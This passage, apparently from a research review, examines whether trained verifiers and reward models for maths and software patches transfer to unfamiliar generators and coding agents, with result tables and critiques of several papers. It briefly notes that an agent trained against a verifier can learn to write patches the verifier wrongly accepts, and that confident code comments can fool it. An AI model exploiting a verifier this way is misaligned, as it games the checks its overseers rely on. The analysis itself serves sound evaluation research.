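| Qwen3-1.7B | 65.8 | 76.0 | 77.9 | 79.9 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.4 | 80.8 | 84.1 | 83.5 | 84.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.2 | 79.9 | 83.2 | 82.4 | 83.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 51.6 | 46.0 | 62.4 | 61.0 | 63.3 |
| Average | 64.4 | 69.1 | 73.9 | 74.1 | 74.4 |

State propagation beat a single sample by 4 to 18 points for every generator. Its lead over the other good verifiers is too small to mean much, and four of the seven other verifiers did better on LLaMA3.3-70B and Qwen3-1.7B. The figures are averages over pool sizes, so they don't show whether accuracy fell in the largest pools, as it did for Zhang and colleagues.

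The verifier trained only on step labels failed most clearly. It added 10.2 points for Qwen3-1.7B but only 0.7 for Qwen3-8B, and on the DeepSeek model it did 5.6 points worse than a single sample. That model is a Qwen3-8B trained to reason at length like DeepSeek, and such models often make mistakes and then correct them. The human labellers stopped at the first error, so their data contain almost no corrections. Human labels may not depend on a model to finish the solutions, but the labelled solutions still reflect one generator's way of writing.

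The DeepSeek model's 51.6% is strangely low next to plain Qwen3-8B's 79.2%. If a length limit cut off many of the DeepSeek model's solutions, a verifier could score badly just by failing to recognise unfinished solutions, even if it judged finished ones well.

Modeling repairs explains little of the difference between verifiers. Without it, average accuracy fell only from 74.4% to 73.6%. Without any step labels, accuracy was still 74.2%, although F1 for finding the first error in a solution fell from 65.8% to 56.2%. Nearly all of the verifier's accuracy in choosing among solutions came from the right-or-wrong labels.

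This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, whose outcome model was the one that failed, but the difference may come from the solutions rather than the labels. Zhang and colleagues trained all their reward models on the same Mistral solutions, while in Gan and colleagues' data the step labels and the right-or-wrong labels belong to different solutions from different generators. The *AceMath* solutions may be more varied, or more like those of the test generators. Adding step labels to the *AceMath* solutions would separate the effect of the labels from that of the solutions. Until someone does that, it seems unwise to say that either kind of label transfers better.

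### Further tests on unseen generators

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports the most pessimistic finding among the tests on models the verifier was not trained on, which is that process reward models are "hard to generalize across policy models and tasks". As the number of samples grew, the chance that at least one was right rose a lot, but the accuracy of the selected answers improved only moderately, particularly on harder problems.

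The paper also compares choosing among finished solutions with search, where the verifier scores partial solutions and the generator continues only the best ones. Choosing among finished solutions usually worked better with the Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow reward models, which the paper attributes to these models transferring poorly to other generators. This makes sense because a search can drop a good solution after a single misjudged step, before the generator has finished it. Search worked better with the Skywork and Qwen2.5-Math reward models.

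Search can also succeed with a new generator. *MASPRM* (2025) describes a process reward model for systems in which several agents work together on a problem. Its developers trained it on the work of Qwen2.5-1.5B agents, then replaced them with Llama3.2-3B agents without changing the reward model. In a tree search, the reward model beat the generator's own probabilities by 8.7 to 13.0 points, depending on the dataset, and beat an outcome reward model by 4.0 to 8.0 points. This tests transfer to a larger model from another family, but it doesn't measure how much the change of generator hurt performance. Measuring that would require a second reward model trained on the Llama agents' work.

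Reward models in the same system helped much less on a dataset they were not trained on. A reward model trained on GSM8K raised accuracy on GSM8K from 62.5% to 82.9%, while one trained on competition mathematics raised it only to 73.6%. Across four such comparisons, the reward model trained on the other dataset produced 54% to 59% of the gain from the one trained on the matching dataset. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) used solutions from GLM models and likewise found that process reward models with automatic labels did better than outcome models on the task they were built for but did poorly on others.

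The best-controlled comparison of generators uses questions with images. *PRM-BAS* (2025) trained a process reward model on solutions from Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The reward model also helped generators whose solutions were not in the training data, including two from the InternVL2 family. One of these unseen generators raised its average score over four benchmarks by 7.5 points to 50.9. *PRM-BAS* then trained two more reward models, one on solutions from each Qwen generator, and used both with Qwen2-VL-7B. The one trained on Qwen2-VL-7B's own solutions did significantly better. So a verifier can help a generator from another family, yet still do worse when it is trained on a closely related model's solutions instead of the generator's own. A test that reports only the improvement over no verifier will miss this difference.

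### Retraining a method or transferring a verifier

Developers can retrain a verifier that loses accuracy on a new generator, and this can work even if the verifier is smaller than the generator. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, trained verifiers to write feedback on Qwen3-8B's solutions, which the generator then revised. On hard problems, the system reached 26.4% with a 4-billion-parameter verifier and 27.4% with an 8-billion-parameter one. Both verifiers had learned from Qwen3-8B's attempts, so the result doesn't show how well they work with an unseen generator.

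Papers don't always distinguish between a method that generalises and a trained verifier that transfers. The method generalises if researchers can repeat the training for another generator and get another good verifier. The verifier transfers if it works on another generator as it is, without new labels.

*HSRM* (Li and Zhu, August 2026) describes a verifier that reads the generator's hidden states instead of the text of its solution. Hidden states are the lists of numbers that the model computes internally as it writes, and the verifier reads them at the end of each reasoning step. A small network with about 2 million parameters turns them into a score. Most of the experiments use Qwen3 generators, but the paper also tests three Llama models under the heading of cross-family generalisation. The table gives the percentage of problems solved when the verifier picks one of eight solutions.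 It compares HSRM with EORM, a verifier with about 55 million parameters that reads only the text.

| Generator | GSM8K, EORM (text) | GSM8K, HSRM | GSM8K, oracle | MATH-500, EORM (text) | MATH-500, HSRM | MATH-500, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40.3 | 48.4 | 72.2 | 26.5 | 30.1 | 61.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75.1 | 81.1 | 93.0 | 43.4 | 47.9 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.2 | 88.3 | 96.0 | 52.3 | 56.8 | 87.1 |

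HSRM won all six comparisons, by 3.1 to 8.1 points. Li and Zhu trained a new HSRM and a new EORM on each Llama model's solutions, so the results show that the method isn't limited to Qwen, but not that an HSRM trained on Qwen would work on Llama. In most cases it couldn't run, because the verifier's first layer has to match the size of the model's hidden states, which have 2,048 numbers at each position in Qwen3-1.7B and 5,120 in Qwen3-14B.

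Equal sizes wouldn't solve the problem, because each model develops its own internal code during training. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B both use 4,096 numbers, but the 300th might rise with doubt about a calculation in one model and have to do with punctuation in the other. A verifier trained on the first model's numbers would produce more or less arbitrary scores from the second's. In text, "12 × 4 = 48" means the same whichever model wrote it, so a verifier that reads text can run on any generator's solutions, although it may still judge them badly.

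In one comparison on GSM8K, a small text verifier that Li and Zhu trained from scratch had a within-problem AUROC of only 0.519, against 0.714 for HSRM. The verifier had to learn to read mathematics from the solutions to a few hundred problems, whereas hidden states come from a model that can already do so. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which reads text but starts from a capable language model, stayed ahead of HSRM on the harder datasets. The table therefore does not show that text contains less information about correctness. Li and Zhu also transferred trained HSRMs from GSM8K and MATH-500 to a set of olympiad problems, with good results, but they kept the same generator.

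Hidden states also vary with how the generator works. When Qwen3-4B reasoned at length before answering, an HSRM that read the whole process had a within-problem AUROC of 0.672, and one that read only the final answer section had 0.884. Li and Zhu suggest that hidden states from the middle of the reasoning may reflect mistakes that the model later corrects. Such corrections may also have contributed to the step-label verifier's failure on the DeepSeek model.

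Retraining may need so little labelled data that the lack of transfer hardly matters for a single generator. With labelled solutions to only 25 problems, HSRM reached 83.4% on GSM8K with Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 86.2% with 500 problems. The lack of transfer is a bigger obstacle when choosing among answers from several models. HSRM is trained only to compare one generator's solutions to the same problem, so a solution that the Qwen verifier scores 3 isn't necessarily more likely to be right than one that the Llama verifier scores 2. Choosing between them would require calibration for each model and access to both models' hidden states, which companies that sell access to their models don't usually provide.

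## Software patches: trained verifiers applied to other coding agents

Verifiers for software have a mixed record on models outside their training data. In the earliest test, from 2022, verifiers trained on weaker models' programs were almost useless for choosing among a stronger model's programs. Later verifiers have transferred better, but the agents in those tests often shared a model family or a set of tools with the agents that produced the training data.

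The usual test is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues (mostly bug reports) from open-source Python projects. A coding agent reads an issue, explores the project's files and submits a patch, which is a list of lines to remove and add. An agent is a language model plus a scaffold, the program that gives the model its instructions and tools. Scaffolds such as OpenHands and SWE-agent can run many different models, so an agent the verifier was not trained on may have a new model, a new scaffold or both.

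Martinez and Franch (2026) point out in *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* that the issues come without tests that expose the bug, which is also what developers face when someone reports a problem. A verifier has to choose among patches without seeing the tests from the developers' own fix, which are used afterwards to decide whether a patch is right. The public leaderboard is a convenient source of candidate patches, and Martinez and Franch counted 99 entries on it. Many of them run on Claude models, so agents with different names may use the same model.

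### An early test with programming puzzles

In *Fault-Aware Neural Code Rankers* (2022), Inala, Wang and colleagues trained verifiers called CodeRankers to choose among short programs without running them. OpenAI's Codex, GPT-J and two sizes of GPT-Neo each wrote 100 programs per problem, and unit tests supplied the labels. Most versions of the ranker learned to predict both whether a program was correct and how it failed if it wasn't, for example by crashing or giving the wrong output.

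The researchers then had rankers trained on each generator's programs choose among Codex's programs for 600 puzzles.

| Programs the ranker learned from | Chosen program is correct | Chosen program runs without crashing |
|---|---|---|
| No ranker, random choice | 26.0% | 69.7% |
| Codex | 39.6% | 87.0% |
| GPT-J | 28.3% | 83.6% |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 26.9% | 83.6% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 27.3% | 81.8% |
| A quarter of each set | 39.1% | 88.1% |
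| All four sets in full | 42.3% | 91.0% |

The rankers trained on other models' programs were good at spotting crashes, with 70% to 80% of the Codex ranker's improvement. But they got only 7% to 17% of its improvement in picking correct programs, and with 600 puzzles the smallest of these gains could be noise. This makes sense because an undefined variable is an error in any program, but you can only catch a program that runs and does the wrong thing by understanding the puzzle.

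The weaker models also supplied fewer correct examples, about 20,000 from GPT-J and 10,000 from each GPT-Neo, compared with 70,000 from Codex, but this probably isn't the main explanation. A ranker trained on a quarter of each model's programs did almost as well as the Codex ranker, even though its training set contained only about 27,500 correct programs, not many more than GPT-J's. Including some programs from Codex seems to have mattered more than the number of correct examples. A weak model's correct programs presumably solve mostly easy puzzles, so a ranker trained on them sees few correct solutions to hard ones.

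The Codex ranker's own gain may be a little inflated, because Inala and colleagues used the same 600 puzzles to decide when to stop training. On 5,000 much harder test puzzles, the ranker raised Codex's accuracy only from 3.8% to 4.5%.

### Reading the whole record

Along with a patch, a coding agent produces a record of its work, often called a trajectory, which contains its reasoning, the files it opened, the commands it ran and their output. In *LatentSift*, Han, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that a verifier used 51,700 tokens on average to read one trajectory from the coding agent DeepSWE-Preview.

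The record can contain good evidence of whether the patch is correct, such as whether the agent reproduced the bug and whether the bug was gone after the edit. It also contains many more of the agent's habits, such as the order in which it uses its tools and how it comments on its progress. A verifier that reads only the patch has access to neither.

Most tests of record-reading verifiers don't include unfamiliar agents. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier on records from Qwen3-Coder and Claude 4 models, all working in OpenHands. Using it to choose among 32 attempts per issue raised the share of issues solved from 51.6% to 62.0% for Qwen3-Coder-Flash and from 67.0% to 74.6% for Qwen3-Coder-Max. Both models belong to the Qwen3-Coder line, which was in the training data.

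Shum and colleagues found that verifiers trained on fewer than 5,000 records could get worse as the number of candidates grew, while those trained on more than 20,000 generally improved. They attribute the decline to unfamiliar records, which are more likely to turn up in a larger pool.

*SWE-Critix* (Hu and Chong, 2026) has a much larger test set, with 43,445 records on issues left out of training. Its verifier judged 78% of the records correctly, compared with 66% for always answering "solved". But on one of the three sources of issues, the verifier scored 62%, below the 68% for always answering "solved". Every record came from Qwen3-Coder-480B in OpenHands, and Hu and Chong leave other models and scaffolds to future work.

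### A verifier that reads only patches

*Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents R4P, a verifier that reads the issue and four proposed patches together, reasons in writing, then lists the patches it considers correct. Judging the patches together helps because one patch can reveal a case that another has missed. Even without verifier training, the underlying model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, judged 61.9% of patches correctly in groups of four, compared with 55.9% one at a time.

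All the training patches came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in OpenHands, which attempted 2,438 issues six times each. The results were labelled using unit tests. Xu and colleagues then trained R4P by reinforcement learning, with a reward equal to the share of patches it judged correctly out of four. Since one agent produced all the training patches, R4P couldn't learn which agents are reliable, but it could still have learned signs of correctness specific to Claude's patches.

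The test used 1,340 patches, one from each of four SWE-bench leaderboard agents for each of 335 issues. R4P judged 72.2% of them correctly, about 10 points more than the same model without the training. Some larger models without this training did slightly better, including GPT-5 at 76.2%. The last column below shows the accuracy of a baseline that gives all of an agent's patches the same verdict, whichever is correct more often for that agent.

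| Agent | In common with the training agent | Patches that are correct | R4P's accuracy | Same verdict every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet in OpenHands | Model family and scaffold | 59.4% | 72.8% | 59.4% |
| Devstral Small in OpenHands | Scaffold | 66.6% | 74.0% | 66.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet in SWE-agent | Model family | 40.6% | 66.9% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o in SWE-agent | Neither | 33.1% | 75.2% | 66.9% |

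Only GPT-4o in SWE-agent is new in both respects, and R4P beats the constant verdict there by 8 points, which is decent evidence of transfer. The lead is largest, at 13 points, for the agent most like the one in the training data, which could mean that R4P works less well on the others. But with 335 patches per agent, each accuracy has a margin of error of about five points.

The paper doesn't report how many issues R4P would solve by choosing one patch from each group of four. The closest result is a test on pairs, each with one right and one wrong patch for the same issue, where R4P picked the right one 69.8% of the time. Always choosing the patch from the more successful agent might work about as well. If the pairs mix the four agents evenly and the agents fail independently, their success rates imply that this rule would be right about 69% of the time. It would be right more often if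 the agents tend to fail on the same issues. R4P had no access to the success rates, so its choices must have depended on the patches themselves. But a team that knew the rates might gain little from using R4P with these four agents.

R4P did improve selection for another new agent. Xu and colleagues built a simple agent called Mini-SE on Qwen3-32B and trained it using R4P's verdicts as the reward. Mini-SE solved 26.2% of issues with a single attempt and 32.8% when R4P chose among 16 attempts. This is a fairly demanding test because Mini-SE had learned to write patches that R4P accepts, including any that R4P wrongly accepts.

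### R4P against verifiers that read records

Xu and colleagues also applied R4P to patches from the DeepSWE agent. DeepSWE has its own verifier, which had an advantage because it was trained on records like the ones in this test. R4P did about as well as that verifier without reading the records. Other verifiers that read records had done well on Mini-SE but did worse on DeepSWE. Xu and colleagues conclude that reading records makes a verifier depend on one agent's way of working.

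This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the records. R4P has 32 billion parameters, while DeepSWE's verifier has 14 billion. R4P also writes out its reasoning and compares four patches, while the record-reading verifiers judge one attempt at a time. Any of these differences could help R4P judge patches from a new agent. A cleaner test would train two copies of one model on the same runs, one on the patches and the other on the full records, and apply both to a new agent.

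Reading only the patch removes many clues about which agent wrote it, but not all of them. In *AgenTag*, Ghaleb (2026) trained classifiers to tell which of five coding agents had written a proposed change on GitHub. A classifier reached an F1 of 0.89 using the description and commit messages, and 0.59 using only the added code, which is still far above the roughly 0.2 expected from guessing. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) lists the use of conditional statements and comments among the features that distinguish Claude Code.

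The 0.59 is only a rough guide to what a verifier could detect. Ghaleb used at most the first 4,000 characters of added code and didn't fine-tune the model that processed them, so a large verifier might detect more. But the five agents worked on different projects, and the code may partly have revealed the project, which wouldn't help a verifier when all the candidates fix the same issue.

Wording can also influence a verifier that reads only patches. In one case Xu and colleagues describe, the web framework Django had a bug that changed part of its request handling even when it then skipped the component that needed the change. Two of four patches correctly kept the changed version in a temporary variable until Django had decided to use the component. R4P accepted both, but it also accepted a wrong patch that started the component before making the change. That patch had a comment explaining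 that the change would happen only if the component was used, and R4P's written analysis repeated the comment. An agent that writes confident explanations for incorrect code could probably mislead R4P in the same way.

Leaving out the record therefore doesn't make a verifier independent of the agent that wrote the patch. It removes some sources of error with a new agent, such as an unfamiliar sequence of commands, but also removes test output that might have shown the patch to be wrong.

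### Swapping verifiers between agents

Experiments by Han and colleagues from September 2026 allow a more direct comparison of familiar and unfamiliar agents. They generated 16 attempts at each SWE-bench Verified issue with the DeepSWE agent and 16 with the R2E-Gym agent, then applied each agent's official verifier to both sets of attempts. Both verifiers read full records. The table gives the percentage of issues solved.

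| Verifier | DeepSWE agent | R2E-Gym agent |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE's verifier | 59.3 | 49.7 |
| R2E-Gym's verifier | 58.0 | 46.6 |

DeepSWE's verifier beat R2E-Gym's on both agents, by 3.1 points on the R2E-Gym agent and 1.3 points on its own. If familiarity with an agent mattered most, each verifier should have won on its own agent. DeepSWE's is probably the better verifier. It builds on Qwen3-14B, while R2E-Gym's builds on the older Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. This fits the finding of Xiao and colleagues that a strong base model matters more than a match between verifier and generator.

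The agents are fairly similar, though. Both run in the R2E-Gym framework and edit files in the same way, and both models are derived from Qwen. The figures also include the effect of running tests. The verifier first discards half of the 16 attempts. The project's existing tests and some newly generated ones then remove more, and the verifier's scores decide among the rest. The tests can hide some of a verifier's mistakes, so the differences between the verifiers alone may be larger.

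In the first of these stages, a much cruder signal worked about as well as the verifiers' scores. When Han and colleagues kept the eight attempts with the fewest steps instead of the eight with the highest scores, the R2E-Gym agent solved 47.6% of issues, slightly more than when its own verifier chose the eight. With the same rule, DeepSWE solved 58.4%, slightly less than with its own verifier. Short records apparently indicate success for both agents. A verifier could learn this pattern without understanding any code and still appear to transfer from one agent to the other.

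LatentSift replaces that first step. It compares the hidden states of the agent's own model with those from successful and failed training runs, so another language model doesn't have to read every record. This cuts the tokens used for verification by roughly half or more, at about the same accuracy. With LatentSift, the DeepSWE agent solved 60.1% of issues and the R2E-Gym agent 47.7%.

The paper evaluates LatentSift on three agents and on two sizes of R2E-Gym's model, but most of the system is new each time:

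- The collection of 1,383 successful and 1,383 failed runs is specific to each agent.
- The two sizes of R2E-Gym's model each have their own collection and their own small trained scorer.
- The text-reading verifier at the end stays the same for both sizes of R2E-Gym's model.
- For the third agent, CWM, which has no public verifier, Han and colleagues retrained all the text-reading verifiers on a Llama model.

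As with HSRM in mathematics, these results show that the method works on several agents, but not that a trained filter works on a new agent. Only the paper's swap of official verifiers and its reuse of R2E-Gym's verifier on the smaller model are relevant to transfer. With R2E-Gym's verifier and without LatentSift, the smaller model solved 43.3% of issues and the larger one 46.6%, but the paper has no verifier trained for the smaller model as a baseline.

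### Running the patches instead of reading them

Software offers a way to choose that doesn't depend on learned signs of correctness. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *TestGRAD*, had a language model write tests for each issue and ran them on patches from up to six leading agents. The procedure works as follows:

1. The language model studies the project's existing tests to learn how they set up data and check results.
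2. It adds new tests, corrects old ones that the fix should change, and deletes obsolete ones.
3. The system runs the tests on every patch. If each test gives the same result for all the patches, the tests are no help in choosing, so the language model tries again, up to eight times, with a summary of approaches that have repeatedly failed.
4. Once some patches pass a test that others fail, a separate language-model checker uses the results to pick the final patch.

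Correcting old tests matters because a correct patch can break them. In one Django issue, the fix adds a setting to the project's output, but an existing test checks for the output without it. If that test weren't corrected, it would reject the correct patch and accept the wrong ones.

He and colleagues report that the best single agent solved 79.2% of the 500 issues. TestGRAD reached 84.2% with four agents. Oracle accuracy was 87.0%, so TestGRAD recovered 5.0 of the 7.8 points between the best single agent and the oracle, or 64%. An untrained language-model judge did not improve accuracy on the same patches.

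The true gain may be smaller. The paper gives 79.8% as the expected result of picking at random between the first two agents, which is impossible if neither solves more than 79.2%. Its figures for that pair imply that the second agent, from the company Sonar, solves 80.4% alone. If so, TestGRAD gains 3.8 points and recovers 58% of the gap, which is still a good result with agents this strong.

Which agent wrote a patch matters much less here because test results depend on what the patched program does. Two patches that make the program behave identically get the same results, even if their variable names and comments differ. TestGRAD also doesn't train on labelled patches, so it isn't fitted to any particular agent. It writes new tests for each issue, and adding an agent to the pool requires no new labels or retraining.

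The tests can be wrong or fail to distinguish a correct patch from an incorrect one. Without the repeated attempts, TestGRAD solved 75.0% of issues, fewer than the best agent alone. Choosing the patch that passed the most tests, without looking for tests that distinguish between the patches, solved 80.8%. The final checker is also a language model, so the patches' style could influence it if it reads them as well as the test results.

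Expanding the pool to all six agents raised oracle accuracy to 88.0% but lowered TestGRAD's result to 83.4%. The last two agents were weaker and added more wrong patches than useful new ones. Adding a model to the pool can therefore lower a selector's accuracy, even if the selector works well on patches from unfamiliar models.

TestGRAD is also slow and uses many tokens. It took 12 to 23 minutes and 0.7 to 1.7 million tokens per issue, depending on the language model that writes the tests, and it needs a working copy of the project to run them in. R4P judges a patch in about a second from the text alone, so it can also help with projects that are hard to install or run.

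## Checks written as Python programs and reused on other models

TestGRAD needs new tests for every issue. It takes less work to write a few checks for a whole kind of task and run them on every answer. In *AutoPyVerifier*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) had language models write such checks as Python functions. They used GPT-4.1's answers to find out which checks work, then applied those checks unchanged to answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In three of four tasks, the checks were on average about as accurate on Gemini's answers as on GPT-4.1's. This is weaker evidence of transfer than it seems, because both models answered the same questions and some checks rely on a language model to supply the values they compare.

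The idea of learning checks from labelled outputs predates AutoPyVerifier. *SPADE* (Shankar, Li and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4 write Python checks based on the instructions developers had added to their prompts over time, then used about 75 labelled outputs per application to pick a small set of those checks. AutoPyVerifier also revises its checks based on which answers they get wrong.

### How the search works

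The search starts from a list of questions, answers and labels. In the example on PyPI's *AutoPyVerifier* page, the question is to solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0. An answer that gives 2 and 3 has the label 1, and one that gives 1 and 6 has the label 0. The search then works as follows:

1. A language model reads the task description and some labelled answers and writes up to three sets of checks. Each check returns true or false, and each set has a rule for combining the results, usually that an answer must pass every check.
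2. The system runs each set on all the labelled answers and compares its verdicts with the labels.
3. It picks one set to improve.
4. The language model reads that set's code, with up to ten answers that the set wrongly accepted and ten that it wrongly rejected, and diagnoses the mistakes.
5. The language model writes up to three revised sets, in which it can add, rewrite or delete checks or change the combining rule. The system tests these too.
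6. After 20 rounds of steps 3 to 5, the system returns the set with the highest F1, preferring the smaller set if two are tied.

In step 3, the system picks the set with the highest value of

$$F_1 + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1+T)}{1+t}} - \beta m + \gamma f$$

Here *T* is the total number of picks the search has made so far, *t* is the number of times it has picked this set, and *m* is the number of checks in the set. The last term, *f*, is 1 if the set correctly labels more than half of the right answers and more than half of the wrong ones, and 0 otherwise. Suppose all three weights are 0.1 and *T* is 10. A set with an F1 of 0.60 and three checks that the search has already picked four times scores 0.47. A set with an F1 of 0.55 and two checks that it has never picked scores 0.60, so the search works on the second set. This keeps the search from spending all its rounds on a set that scored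 well early.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka tried three values for each weight, 27 combinations in all, and report the best run. Each run had up to 63 sets, so they may have picked the best set from about 1,700 candidates, all scored on the same labelled answers. AIME, a mathematics competition, had only 60 labelled answers. The scores on GPT-4.1's answers are therefore probably too high. The scores on Flash-Lite's answers are more trustworthy because the search never used those answers.

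### What a check looks like

One of the four tasks, ComplexFuncBench, has requests such as planning a trip, which a model can fulfil only by calling several functions in the right way. The best set for this task, written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, includes a check that the model successfully called the functions the request seems to need. Simplified to one of its rules, it looks like this:

```python
def taxi_search_succeeded(request, available, successful):
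    words = ["taxi", "cab", "ride"]
    if "Search_Taxi" in available and any(w in request for w in words):
        return "Search_Taxi" in successful
    return True
```

If a user asks for a taxi and the model never gets a result from the taxi search, the check rejects the answer, whichever model wrote it. A reader can also spot a bug in the code, which nobody could do by reading a neural network's parameters. The code looks for "cab" anywhere in the request, including inside "cabin", so a flight request that mentions cabin class can trigger the taxi rule.

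Some checks are less transparent because they don't work from the raw answer. They list the fields they need, and a language model fills these in after reading the question and the answer. The main AIME check compares the final answer with a field called "reference_answer", but the paper doesn't explain where its value comes from. If it were always the official answer, the check would repeat the grading, and its F1 should be close to 100 instead of 80.1. Perhaps the language model sometimes worked out the answer itself. In that case, the code only compares two numbers, and the difficult part of the verification happens inside the language model, where nobody can read it.

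The programming checks raise the same problem. One uses a field that gives the number of sample tests the program passed, but the checks are not allowed to execute code, and the paper describes no other component that runs these tests. The language model may have estimated the number or left the field empty. If the field is empty, the check accepts the program.

### Results on a second model

Five language models took turns writing the checks. The only new generator was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The table gives the F1 of each final set of checks, first on GPT-4.1's answers and then on Flash-Lite's. LiveCodeBench contains programming problems, and IFBench contains prompts with precise instructions, such as writing exactly three paragraphs.

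| Model that wrote the checks | AIME | LiveCodeBench | ComplexFuncBench | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80.1 → 74.8 | 79.6 → 78.7 | 85.1 → 49.7 | 42.6 → 37.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.8 → 73.3 | 56.8 → 53.9 | 62.4 → 46.1 | 39.5 → 41.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5 → 77.3 | 64.0 → 58.8 | 96.4 → 74.3 | 81.5 → 79.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 51.5 → 91.6 | 49.9 → 58.8 | 84.9 → 55.3 | 51.7 → 41.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.1 → 53.3 | 37.8 → 41.2 | 54.0 → 49.7 | 59.1 → 63.1 |
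| Rejecting every answer (inferred) | 38.8 → 41.2 | 37.8 → 41.2 | 27.7 → 49.7 | 39.5 → 41.5 |

The last row is an inference from the paper's figures. The reported scores fit an average of two F1 values, one for detecting right answers and one for detecting wrong ones. GPT-4.1 solves 36.7% of the AIME problems, so a set of checks that rejected every answer would have an F1 of 0 for right answers and 77.6 for wrong ones. The average of the two is 38.8, which is exactly the score of three of the five initial AIME sets.

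Pezeshkpour and Hruschka measure transfer differently, by how much the final set of checks improves on the initial set when both judge Flash-Lite's answers. The final set did better in 16 of the 20 settings, with the largest gain, 54.4 points, for Gemini 3.1 Pro on IFBench. The two sets did equally well in three settings, including GPT-5.4 on ComplexFuncBench, and the final set did 3.6 points worse for GPT-5.4 mini on the same task.

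These gains can be misleading. On IFBench, the score of GPT-5.4 mini's checks on Flash-Lite's answers rose from 22.4 to 41.5. A set of checks would score about 22.4 by accepting every answer and about 41.5 by rejecting every answer, so the 19-point gain may not reflect any ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Only 13 of the 20 final sets scored higher on Flash-Lite's answers than they would have by rejecting all of them.

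The failures on ComplexFuncBench are just as hard to interpret. If rejecting every answer scores 49.7, Flash-Lite got only about three of the 240 requests right. GPT-5.4's checks apparently rejected all or nearly all of Flash-Lite's answers, and were right about 99% of the time. Accepting one of the three right answers, with no other change, would have raised the score to 74.8, so this task provides almost no evidence about whether the checks transfer to Flash-Lite.

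AIME and LiveCodeBench are more informative. When reused on another model, GPT-5.4's checks lost 5.3 points on AIME and 0.9 on LiveCodeBench, while Claude Haiku's lost 19.8 on AIME. Oddly, Gemini 3.1 Flash's checks did 40 points better on the new model. Perhaps more of Flash-Lite's failed attempts had an obvious defect, such as no final answer, but with 60 problems, a few answers also make a large difference to the score.

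In some ways this is a cleaner test than the one in *PromptPort*, where including answers from familiar models made any loss on the new ones look smaller. GPT-4.1 wrote all the labelled answers used in the search and Flash-Lite wrote all the test answers, so the checks couldn't score well by learning which of several models is more accurate. People can also read the checks to see which rules carried over.

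But Flash-Lite answered the same questions that the search had used. A check that treats certain questions as hard could do well on both models without judging the answers. Flash-Lite also appears to be less accurate than GPT-4.1 on all four tasks, so the test doesn't show whether the checks would catch a stronger model's mistakes.

### How a program can encode one model's habits

A check written in Python can still be specific to one model's programs. For problems with large inputs, one check in GPT-5.4's initial set for LiveCodeBench rejected programs containing the line `for last_diff in dp[j]`. The variable names are so specific that the check probably came from one of GPT-4.1's failed programs. Another model could write the same slow loop with different names and pass. The search later dropped this check, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that it will drop every check of this kind.

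The final set has a check for comments that express doubt, such as "maybe" and "but that's too slow". These may be good signs of failure in GPT-4.1's programs, but the check would also penalise a model that thinks aloud in its comments before finding a correct solution. On ComplexFuncBench, a similar check uses a list of phrases such as "try again shortly" to identify answers in which the model gives up. It would miss answers from a new model that gives up in different words.

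A check can also encode a limitation of the grader. One check in IFBench rejects bullet points that begin with bold text because, according to a comment in the code, the official grading program can't handle them. That check should transfer to any model, but only as long as the grader stays the same.

The accuracy of a hand-written checking program can depend on which model it checks, even when the program has the answer key. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (*From Accuracy to Robustness*, 2025) tested three programs that compare mathematical answers with a key. More than 99% of the answers the programs accepted were right, but on the hardest dataset they accepted as few as 78% of a strong model's right answers. They could fail, for example, to match 3 hours with 180 minutes. The programs missed more right answers from stronger models, which solve harder problems whose answers are more difficult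 to match. Such a program would put the best model at a disadvantage when choosing among answers from several models.

Research on agents gives mixed evidence on how well rules based on one model's mistakes work for other models. Xu, Wen and Li (2026), in *Adapting the Interface, Not the Model*, used the failures of one small Qwen model to write rules and advice for agents, such as blocking invalid actions before they run. The same rules improved results in 132 of 144 combinations of model and environment, and three frontier models gained 3.5 points on average. *Self-Harness* (2026) argues that such rules and advice have to be fitted to each model because models fail in different ways. These findings can both be true, because a rule about which actions a system allows applies to every model but helps only those that break it.

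### Which tasks suit such checks

Checks work best when the requirement can be written as code. On IFBench, a program can find "exactly three paragraphs" in the prompt and count the paragraphs in the answer. This is probably why Gemini 3.1 Pro's checks scored almost the same on both models. However, the final set is one function with 32 rules, many of them tied to specific wording in the prompts. A new prompt that asked for "no fewer than 50 distinct words" instead of "at least 50 unique words" would not trigger the corresponding rule.

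Board games suit this approach even better because their rules are complete. Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026), in *AutoHarness*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash write a function for each of 145 text games that decides whether a move is legal, then revise it using feedback from the game. The final functions allowed no illegal moves in new test games. They should work on any model's moves, although Lou and colleagues didn't test this. They don't judge whether a legal move is a good one. The study left out nine games played in free text, such as Mafia.

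Mathematical reasoning and programming are harder to check. A program can confirm that a solution ends in one clear answer or that code has the required function name, but wrong solutions often pass these checks too. To catch the remaining errors, the program has to solve the problem, run the code or ask a language model. AutoPyVerifier's final sets contain more checks of internal consistency and logic than its initial sets, but checks of format and structure are still the most common.

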